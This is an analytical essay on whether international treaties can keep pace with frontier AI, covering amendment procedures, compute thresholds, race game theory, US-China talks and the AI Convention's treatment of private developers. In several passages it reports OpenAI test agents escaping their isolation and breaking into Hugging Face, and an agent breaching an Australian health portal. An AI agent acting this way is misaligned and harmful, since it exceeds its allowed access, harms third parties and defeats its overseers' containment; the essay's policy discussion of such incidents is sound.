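The length of task that AI models can handle grows 64-fold in 24 months if it doubles every four months, and about 13-fold if it doubles every 196 days. If models could handle half-hour tasks when the treaty opened for signature, models 24 months later could handle tasks of 32 hours at the first rate and about six and a half hours at the second. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 is a doubling time of 89 days, which would produce growth of nearly 300-fold.

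These are extrapolations from a trend, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its tests could not confirm the 32-hour figure. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for a job that requires reliability, and a 64-fold increase in task length does not mean a 64-fold increase in danger.

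Even the slowest of these rates would change what some legal duties require in practice. When a model summarises one asylum file at a time, an official can oversee it by checking each answer. An agent that works alone for six hours may take thousands of steps, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of using it. The duty of oversight still applies, but somebody has to decide again what satisfies it.

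### How a compute threshold ages

A numerical threshold can become outdated even if everyone agrees on what it means. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks.

Suppose a legal threshold is set at 10^25 FLOP, the compute needed for a given capability, and the compute needed then falls threefold each year. After two years, the capability would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could then build a model with that capability while staying well below the threshold, which would be nine times too high for its purpose. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the capability would need only about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and the threshold would be 36 times too high. Both rates are assumptions,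 and progress may be faster for some capabilities than for others.

A compute threshold can also become too low. If legislators want to cover only the most capable current models, they need to raise the threshold as frontier developers use more compute, or the extra duties will eventually apply to ordinary models. Legislators therefore need to know whether the threshold is meant to identify a dangerous capability or the leading companies, since the two purposes may require moving it in opposite directions.

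The EU can deal with this fairly quickly. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can also apply the extra duties to an individual model that falls below the threshold. EU states have given common institutions the power to make law for them. The Council of Europe has no such power over the parties to its treaties, so a treaty that adopted the EU's threshold would lack the EU's means of updating it.

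### Leaving the details out

The simplest way to keep a treaty from falling behind AI is to leave numerical thresholds out of it. The AI Convention has no compute threshold and does not depend on any particular kind of model. Hoxtell argues that because its duties apply to activities throughout a system's life, it can cover new developments without amendments and the political fights they bring. In a 2021 consultation, some companies and technical experts warned that rigid rules might not keep pace with technology, and the final text largely avoids that problem.

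The argument is right about the treaty text, but someone still has to update the detailed rules. If national legislatures do it, they may move at very different speeds and reach different answers. The Conference of the Parties could issue guidance, much as the cybercrime committee does, but the Conference will not exist until the convention enters into force. Under the treaty, the parties set the Conference's rules of procedure, so the first countries to ratify will largely decide how active it can be.

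The Council of Europe developed HUDERIA with the Alan Turing Institute as a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiating committee published it in November 2024, and any state can use it without signing the treaty. In June 2025, the Council ran training on it for about 100 participants from 30 countries. Because HUDERIA is voluntary, it is much easier to revise than a treaty, but governments and companies can also ignore it. Hoxtell notes that its flexibility may also lead countries to apply the treaty inconsistently.

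### Protocols and faster amendments

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, to which states would add protocols as they learned more about AI. This responds to the Collingridge dilemma, because governments could act early without settling every detail before they understood the technology.

The difficulty is that the protocols can take a decade or more to follow. Villalobos and Maas point out that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement entered into force 11 and 22 years after the UN climate convention. The two main protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that choosing a framework convention is often a sign of political deadlock, which makes the later protocols hard to negotiate too. The Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the major exception.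 States concluded it less than three years after its parent convention, and it entered into force four months after the parent did.

Villalobos and Maas propose reducing the wait by putting specific duties in the first treaty wherever states already agree, and by listing the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. A deadline can make governments meet, but they may still fail to agree on a protocol or ratify it.

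The Montreal Protocol also has a useful way to tighten limits on chemicals already on its lists without new ratifications. Its parties first try to reach consensus on such an "adjustment". If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN sends formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

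The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, uses a different method called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments count as accepted after a set period of at least a year unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Accepted amendments take effect six months later, except for governments that objected. The previous version, from 1960, required two thirds of the parties to actively accept each amendment. The parties adopted six sets of amendments to it between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force.

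Under Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty, every party must normally accept an amendment before it takes effect. However, the Committee of Ministers can decide unanimously that a particular amendment will take effect after three years unless any party objects. This procedure is not yet available because Convention 108+ is not in force.

We can compare these procedures by estimating how far a compute threshold would drift during each one, using the same two assumed rates. The times exclude earlier negotiations.

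| Procedure | Time | Drift at threefold a year | Drift at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | 6 months after notice | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Tacit acceptance for ship safety | At least 18 months | 5 times | 15 times |
| Three-year clause in Convention 108+ | 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |
| Ratification, as for Budapest's second protocol | 4 years 5 months so far | About 130 times | About 2,700 times |

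Only the Montreal procedure keeps the error small at both rates. A treaty could use it to change a number, such as a compute threshold, but require a protocol for any new kind of duty. The Montreal parties must similarly ratify an amendment before their treaty covers a new chemical.

States give up some control when they accept such a procedure. Ordinarily a government can reject a change by doing nothing, and its parliament can refuse to ratify. Under tacit acceptance, a government that doesn't object by the deadline is treated as having agreed, so a small ministry that misses the deadline may find its country bound by a rule that nobody there examined. Parliament approves the procedure when it ratifies the treaty and may have no vote on later changes. Under the Montreal procedure, a government can also be outvoted, and it can escape the new limit only by leaving the protocol.

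National courts may also refuse to enforce rules that a treaty's parties adopt later. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American judges could enforce. It did so partly to avoid deciding whether Congress could give lawmaking power to an international body. The case did not concern an adjustment of the protocol's limits, but an AI treaty that let its parties rewrite binding rules could face a similar challenge.

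Tacit acceptance leaves governments more freedom because one that objects to a change can stay in the treaty without accepting it. But if a country that hosts several frontier developers objected to a lower compute threshold in an AI treaty, the change would not apply to many of the models it was meant to cover. Under the Montreal procedure, the change would bind that country too, but the country would have to agree in advance that other governments could outvote it on rules for its own companies.

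## Do states have the same interests in an AI treaty?

A government will let others outvote it on rules for its own AI companies only if it expects something more valuable in return. The data-protection and cybercrime treaties required less of their members, most of whom got practical help in exchange for giving up little they wanted to keep.

### What members gained

Under the Budapest Convention, a prosecutor in Japan can ask the Brazilian police for the records that a company in Brazil holds on an email account. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* also lists extradition, unprompted exchanges of information and training for officials. The help covers any crime with electronic evidence, including a murder case that depends on phone messages.

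The Council of Europe's newer count lists 81 parties to its cybercrime convention, up from 76. Any two of them can ask each other for help, which makes 3,240 pairs, and the next country to join would gain 81 partners. Some partners are far more useful than others. For many police forces, help from the United States alone may justify membership, because so many email and cloud companies are based there.

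Convention 108 offered easier transfers of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission should also take membership into account when it judges whether a country protects data well enough to receive it freely from the EU. But a country can get a favourable decision without joining the convention. Uruguay obtained one in 2012, a year before it joined, and Japan has one but has not joined.

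Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can describe these interests. Suppose two states each decide whether to cooperate against cybercrime by passing the necessary laws and answering each other's requests. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters for now.

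| Cybercrime | B cooperates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by refusing. A therefore does better by cooperating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If only A cooperates, it can still prosecute hackers on its own territory. B then gets 2 because it benefits from A's police work without doing any of its own, but it would get 3 by joining in.

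Some evidence suggests that cybercrime laws are worthwhile even for a state acting alone. The Council of Europe reports that by December 2025, 164 states had used the Budapest Convention as a guideline or source for their own laws. At least 83 of them were not parties, so they worked on their laws without gaining the right to other countries' help. "Used as a guideline" can mean very little, but the figure would be hard to explain if cybercrime laws were useful only to members.

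Data protection is similar. A country's privacy law protects its citizens even if no other country has one, and it is more useful when a trading partner has similar rules and data can move between them.

### Three versions of the choice

Limits on AI may offer governments a very different choice. Suppose two states consider an agreement not to train models beyond a certain capability until developers know how to control them. Each can keep to the limit or race ahead.

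| AI limits, first version | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to race or limit their AI development. If B limits, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing, because it gains an economic and military lead, and 3 by limiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited development.

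This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both be better off if both stayed silent. A promise to limit AI is worth little here, since each state would gain by breaking it. A treaty would have to change the payoffs, and in this table a penalty of more than 1 point for racing would be enough. Neither of the older treaties penalizes its members, and under the cybercrime payoffs they do not need to.

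The payoffs change if governments think that racing endangers their own countries, for example because domestic developers could lose control of what they build.

| AI limits, second version | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to limit if B does, since 4 is better than 3, but still prefers to race if B races, since 1 is better than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though each is tempted to leave and chase a hare. Both states limiting and both states racing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither state would gain by changing course alone.

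The choice now depends on trust. If A believes that B will limit with probability p, its expected payoffs are:

limiting = 4p

racing = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Limiting is better when p is more than one half. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. If limiting alone were worth −3 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 80 per cent confident that B would limit too. Whatever the value of p, racing is better by 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating is better by 1 point in the cybercrime game, so more trust would not change the decision in either.

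Whether an AI treaty modelled on the older ones would help therefore depends on which game governments believe they are in. With public commitments and regular meetings but no inspectors or penalties, it could help in a stag hunt by making each side more confident that the other will cooperate, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma. What governments believe matters more than whether they are right, because a government that wrongly thinks racing is safe will still race. If one government sees a stag hunt but knows that the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, it should expect the other to race and will race too.

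### National security in the AI Convention

The negotiators of the AI Convention had to decide whether it should cover national security, where governments compete most directly. Hoxtell, whose account relies heavily on interviews, describes this and the dispute over private companies as the two main sticking points.

The United States wanted the convention to cover national security. According to one interview, part of the reasoning was that governments with little respect for human rights, such as China's, could not then join without accepting duties in this area. American officials also argued that democracies should not excuse themselves on security grounds from a treaty that might become a global standard. According to another interview, the convention was also a possible tool in the Biden administration's contest with rivals such as China.

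The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate to go further in the treaty talks than the final AI Act, which exempts military, defence and national security purposes. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had excluded military purposes but did not explicitly exempt national security. EU governments objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state.

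The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position. Article 3 of the AI Convention excludes activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that governments conduct them consistently with international law, including human rights law. Campaigners had helped secure that wording but still warned that governments could use the exemption to cover abuses.

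The interviews suggest that the EU's position came from an internal dispute about who controls security policy, and it might have been the same without any foreign rival. The American position was hardly an offer to limit a race, since the duties concerned human rights and Washington was prepared for China to stay out. The exclusion therefore doesn't prove that governments see AI as a prisoner's dilemma.

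The negotiations show how little the AI Convention offers a country that does not already share its aims. EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, so joining required little extra of them and helped spread their approach to regulation. American officials wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI. Neither sought a benefit like the foreign evidence or easier data transfers that attracted distant countries to the older treaties.

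Convention 108+ covers national security and defence agencies, but Article 11 lets a party exempt them from particular duties if a law provides for the exemption and it is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The agencies must still be subject to independent and effective review. These rules are stricter than those of the 1981 convention, which let a party exclude whole categories of data files by declaration.

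Governments can accept data-protection rules like those in Convention 108+ partly because the rules leave intelligence agencies with most of their powers. An agency may keep a file on a suspect if it has a legal basis and someone independent can review its work. A limit on AI capabilities, by contrast, could take away a tool that a rival keeps. The convention shows that a treaty text can include national security, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would accept limits on their own power.

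States' interests were also divided over the older treaties. Russia, China and India are still outside the Budapest Convention, and *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) traces the original impetus for the UN cybercrime treaty to Russia. *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (Vietnam News Agency, 2026) reports that 72 countries signed that treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By December 2026, 96 had signed, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia but not the United States, and only three of the 40 necessary ratifications had been made. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the treaty's conference, disagreeing particularly over the role of non-governmental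 groups. Yet the Budapest Convention kept gaining members, because Japan and Brazil can help each other without Russia, although gangs in Russia remain beyond the convention's reach. A limit on frontier AI would suffer much more if the United States or China stayed out, because either could keep the AI race going.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers. Their governments held separate talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, then discussed AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called the September discussion their first AI dialogue under the trade-talks arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

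Later that month, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and China calls it AI. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, and neither statement mentions a limit on development.

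The United States and China also differ on where global rules should come from. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, in remarks quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

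In November, Bessent said he also expected the US-China AI dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, Russia's state news agency, quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments recognise the same danger, although each could use them without slowing its AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The idea builds on a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

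The new version is broader but vague. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to define "major" actions and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is sufficiently involved. The two governments scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN, and the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

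The US government has said explicitly that the talks will not slow American companies. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said there was "no turning back" and called American AI labs "our shield" against foreign AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026).

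American policy that week was consistent with those remarks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration tightened controls on AI chips and restricted Chinese companies from renting them remotely. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, even though China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit.

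### Would a shared fear be enough?

The United States and China both say people must keep control of AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Recent incidents have made the concern more concrete. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

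This fear already gives the two governments a common interest in warning each other. If an American company's agent got loose in Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Washington could gain by quickly explaining what had happened, even if it doubted that Beijing would do the same. The incentives resemble those for cooperating on cybercrime, which may explain why an incident channel was among the first things the two sides agreed on.

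A warning may expose what a company has built. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. The two sides would also need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, and would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

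States have mixed interests in keeping weapons under human control. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval, so each side benefits from keeping command of the largest decisions whatever the other side does. In a fast-moving battle, however, a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In those situations, states could face something like a prisoner's dilemma.

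For limits on development, the answer depends on what exactly each government fears. Take the prisoner's dilemma above and suppose that the first state to race creates a danger that costs both states 2 points. If a second racer adds another 2 points of danger to each, the payoffs become:

| Each racer adds 2 points of danger | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −3, −3 |

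Limiting is now better whatever the other state does, as with cybercrime. But suppose the second racer adds only half a point, because governments think that one reckless state would be almost as dangerous as two. Each state then gets −1.5 if both race. A state that expects its rival to race will race too, since −1.5 is better than −2, and the game is a stag hunt.

To share an interest in a treaty, both governments need to believe that AI is dangerous and that their own restraint would make them safer. Bessent, however, describes Chinese models as dangerous and the American lead as the best defence against them, which makes racing a safety measure. Fear of its own AI could give a government a reason to stop, but if it fears a rival's AI, it has another reason to hurry.

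Even if two governments both feared their own AI, each would need to know that the other did too. Suppose Washington thought there was a 60 per cent chance that Beijing shared its fear, and an 80 per cent chance that Beijing would limit its companies if it did. If Beijing would race without that fear, the chance that it limits its companies is 48 per cent, just below the 50 per cent needed for cooperation in the earlier stag hunt. Washington would race, even though it preferred an agreement and thought Beijing probably did too.

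Friendly statements are weak evidence of a shared fear. In the stag hunt table, a state that plans to race gets 3 if the other side limits and only 1 if the other side races, so even that state has a reason to sound cautious. The chip controls are also ambiguous, because a government would try to hold its rival back in a prisoner's dilemma but might do the same in a stag hunt if it did not trust the rival. An offer to accept a specific limit if the other government does the same would be stronger evidence, especially if the government making the offer delayed one of its own projects to show it was serious. The announced results of the September and November meetings include no such offer.

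All of these tables assume that both states would prefer mutual limits to a race, but a government that expects to win may prefer the race. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot", and if he thinks the lead will last, a race could be worth more than 3 points to Washington. It would then refuse even a treaty that China was certain to keep. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both governments could expect to win.

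On present evidence, a shared fear of losing control is a much stronger basis for incident warnings and some rules on weapons than for limits on development. McGuire suggested the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he thought talking could still help both governments understand the risks.

A serious accident could quickly change states' beliefs about the danger of AI. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He points out that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and he wants them developed before the accident. If American and Chinese officials developed some of them together, each side would also learn how seriously the other takes the danger.

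## What changes when a few firms build the technology?

If the United States and China agreed on a limit, companies would have to comply with it. OpenAI, not the American government, ran the test in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and a handful of similar companies train the models that a treaty on frontier AI would need to cover. Negotiators designed the older data-protection and cybercrime treaties to govern a very different group.

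The data controllers that Convention 108 covers include banks, clinics, schools and online shops. Article 3 of the modernised text, *Convention 108 Plus*, covers data processing "in the public and private sectors" and exempts only what individuals do for personal or household reasons. No international body could supervise millions of organisations, so national authorities do it. Hackers are just as scattered, and each party to the Budapest Convention prosecutes those it can reach.

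Coverage under both treaties grows country by country. A small state that joins brings its clinics or hackers under the common rules, and one that stays out leaves a gap roughly in proportion to its size. Coverage under a treaty on frontier AI would not grow this way.

### Where the frontier developers are

The table shows leading closed and open-weight AI models. It combines September 2026 figures from the performance index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a comparison that the Chinese company Xiaomi cited that month, as SiliconANGLE reported. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, on its own servers, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download.

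| Model | Developer | Country | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 58 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 53 | Closed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46.3 | Open-weight |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 45 | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 44 | Open-weight |

Including Google, Meta and xAI, the other large American developers, would not add a country to the list. An index of this kind is a rough guide to capability. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also train general-purpose models, but none was among the leaders in September.

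Spending is similarly concentrated. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Some of that money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and some of the new data centres are outside the United States, so the figure is a better measure of the companies' resources than of American computing power. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

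### Eighty parties without the two that matter most

If an AI treaty attracted 80 parties, about as many as the Budapest Convention, but neither the United States nor China, it would bind none of the five developers in the table through their home governments. Adding Brazil or Kenya would not change that. Adding the United States would bring in two of the developers, and adding China would bring in the other three.

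The 80 parties would still have some power over these companies, because they are also markets for the companies' products. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used the kind of law that Convention 108 helped to spread to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In response, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and adding an age check.

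That is a success for the older approach, but the order concerned a service that people in Italy were using. OpenAI went on developing models in the United States. A country can set conditions for the sale of a model on its territory, but it has much less power over a model that a company trains and tests abroad and has not yet offered to anyone.

A company can also leave a small market. Suppose that testing a model to a treaty's standard costs a developer €50 million a year, and that it earns €2 million a year in each of the 80 countries. If only one country required the tests, the developer would do better to leave. If all 80 did, leaving would cost it €160 million a year. Testing would still cost €50 million, because each model needs testing only once, so the developer would do better to stay. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a treaty could help its members even without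 the United States or China. The parties would have to commit to refusing untested models together, which is more than either of the older treaties required, and their citizens might lose access to the best models if a company left anyway.

Governments are also customers. The AI Convention applies in full to companies acting for public authorities, which includes work under government contracts and public procurement, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). A welfare office that buys an American chatbot could therefore require the developer's test results as a condition of the sale. This condition, too, would apply only to the system the office buys.

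### The dispute over private companies

The AI Convention's negotiators could have covered private companies by default, as Convention 108+ does and as their own first two drafts did.

In June 2023, a month before the draft that dropped this default, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reported on an American proposal to limit the convention to AI systems used by governments or on their behalf. Under this opt-in model, each country could declare that it would also apply the treaty to private companies. Euractiv called the model somewhat unusual, since governments normally accept a treaty as a whole and then declare which parts they reject. A government that declines to opt in avoids the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies.

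The European Commission preferred an opt-out model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a country exempted them. Hoxtell reports that the Commission argued leaving companies out would "undermine the treaty's effectiveness in regulating AI's impact on society". The opt-out model also matched the AI Act, which binds both public and private developers.

By January 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. According to the National Law Review, European governments wanted American support because the leading AI companies are in the United States, but feared that an American exemption would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

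The American position had domestic causes. In Hoxtell's account, Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could offer only what existing law allowed. Its executive order on AI applied mainly to federal agencies, and the treaty duties it was willing to accept had a similar scope. President Trump later rescinded the order, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees thought the new administration was highly unlikely to ratify the convention.

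The companies themselves had little need to fight. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those represented at the talks, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. American companies expected no new regulation from the treaty, and companies in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Campaigners objected much more strongly, arguing that most of the risks come from how private companies design and use AI.

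### What Article 3 requires

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in model prevailed. The final text, printed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), is a little stronger than the American proposal. Under Article 3(1)(b), every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI activities. A party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to those activities or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change its declaration at any time.

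A party therefore cannot lawfully ignore its companies, but it can lawfully do very little about them. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, new legislation is not always necessary and "administrative and voluntary measures" may be enough. Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that observed the negotiations, interprets the second option in *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) as allowing non-binding codes or self-regulation. It still considered the result better than leaving the private sector out completely.

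Of the 21 signatories, only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declarations in the Dutch register, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will use the AI Act to do the same for companies "placing on the market, making available and using artificial intelligence systems" in its territory. Ukraine instead promised "other appropriate measures with respect to the activities of private entities", without naming any. The United States signed without a declaration and would have to make one if it ratified.

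These declarations may differ less than they appear. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish, because both leave the choice of measures to the state. Norway and Ukraine could each write a detailed statute or rely mostly on existing laws. The parties must report on their measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, so the reports will be better evidence than the declarations. The drafters expected governments that chose the second option to change their approach as their regulation of companies developed.

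Article 3(3) creates another gap, which matters particularly for frontier developers. It exempts research and development on AI systems not yet available for use from the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners wanted duties to apply from the design stage, but according to Hoxtell, governments feared that rules on research would stifle innovation.

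The break-in at Hugging Face shows how uncertain that boundary is. A lawyer could argue that testing agents capable of breaking into other people's computers always has the potential to interfere with privacy, in which case the convention could require precautions before the test. OpenAI could reply that it had designed the test to run in isolation, so the risk arose only because the isolation failed. On that reading, the convention would apply only after the precautions had proved inadequate. Even if the lawyer's reading prevailed, the convention would bind OpenAI only if the company's government had joined and chosen to bind it.

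### What the companies have

A government that wants to know whether an AI model is dangerous usually needs help from the company that built it. In an ordinary data-protection case, by contrast, an inspector can check a bank's records for errors, and in an ordinary hacking case, the victim's server holds much of the evidence.

The company knows how its staff trained the model, what they tried to prevent and which safeguards failed. It also has the test results, and it decides how hard to test and how much to publish. Most importantly, it has the system itself, since the weights of a closed model are on its servers. Even someone who obtained a copy could not work out the model's abilities by reading its billions of numbers. They would have to run the model, with suitable tests and enough computing power.

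Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was hard to establish for the same reason. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could see that someone had entered its systems, while the records of what the agents had been doing were at OpenAI.

The AI Convention deals with this partly by requiring documentation. Article 14 requires parties to ensure that authorised bodies receive relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights. Article 25 requires them to exchange useful information about AI, as appropriate, including risks found in research or in the private sector. But a government can only pass on what its companies have told it, and a government that relies on voluntary measures may have little to share.

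International organisations face the same shortage of knowledge. In 2026 the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026). Such agreements can give officials expertise, but a company that advises its regulators can also influence them.

### Asking a foreign company directly

The 2001 Budapest Convention offers a partial precedent for getting information from a company in another country. Article 18 lets police order a service provider that offers its services in their country to hand over subscriber information, such as a customer's name and billing address. The committee of the convention's parties has advised that this can include a provider based abroad. But police may be unable to enforce the order if the provider has no office or assets in their country.

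The second protocol, which is not yet in force, adds a procedure for requests across borders. Suppose police in Portugal are investigating a fraud and need to know who opened an account with a company in Japan. Under Article 7, they could send an order to the company without first asking the Japanese government to obtain the information. If the company refused, or did not answer within 30 days, the Portuguese police would have to seek enforcement through the Japanese authorities. Japan could also require notice of each order, or refuse to apply the article.

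An AI treaty could copy this sequence. A regulator in one country could ask a developer in another for its safety tests on a named model, set a deadline, and turn to the developer's government if the developer refused. Small countries would benefit most, since they could rely on tests they could not afford to run themselves.

But the data would be much more sensitive. A subscriber's name and address are existing business records, and disclosing them rarely reveals how a company's product works. A report on whether a model can break into well-defended networks could help a competitor or a criminal. Companies would want strict limits on who could read it, and their governments might object on security grounds. The protocol also applies only to specific criminal investigations, whereas a regulator would want the test report before anyone had committed a crime.

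The fallback works only if the company's home government has joined. If 80 countries joined but the United States did not, no American authority would be obliged to help a regulator whose request Anthropic refused. The regulator would have to use whatever power it had over Anthropic's business in its own country.

### Brussels and the White House

The EU has used its market to gain this kind of power. The AI Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and requires those outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and require developers to give it or independent experts access to a model for testing. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

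The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That is large enough to matter, although a developer might accept it in exchange for a long lead over its rivals.

These powers go well beyond anything in the Council of Europe's treaties, and the EU did not need American or Chinese consent to adopt them. Their effect depends on the size of the EU's market, so a smaller country could copy the law without gaining the same influence. It also depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe, so the AI Act is much less useful against a model that a company keeps for its own research in California.

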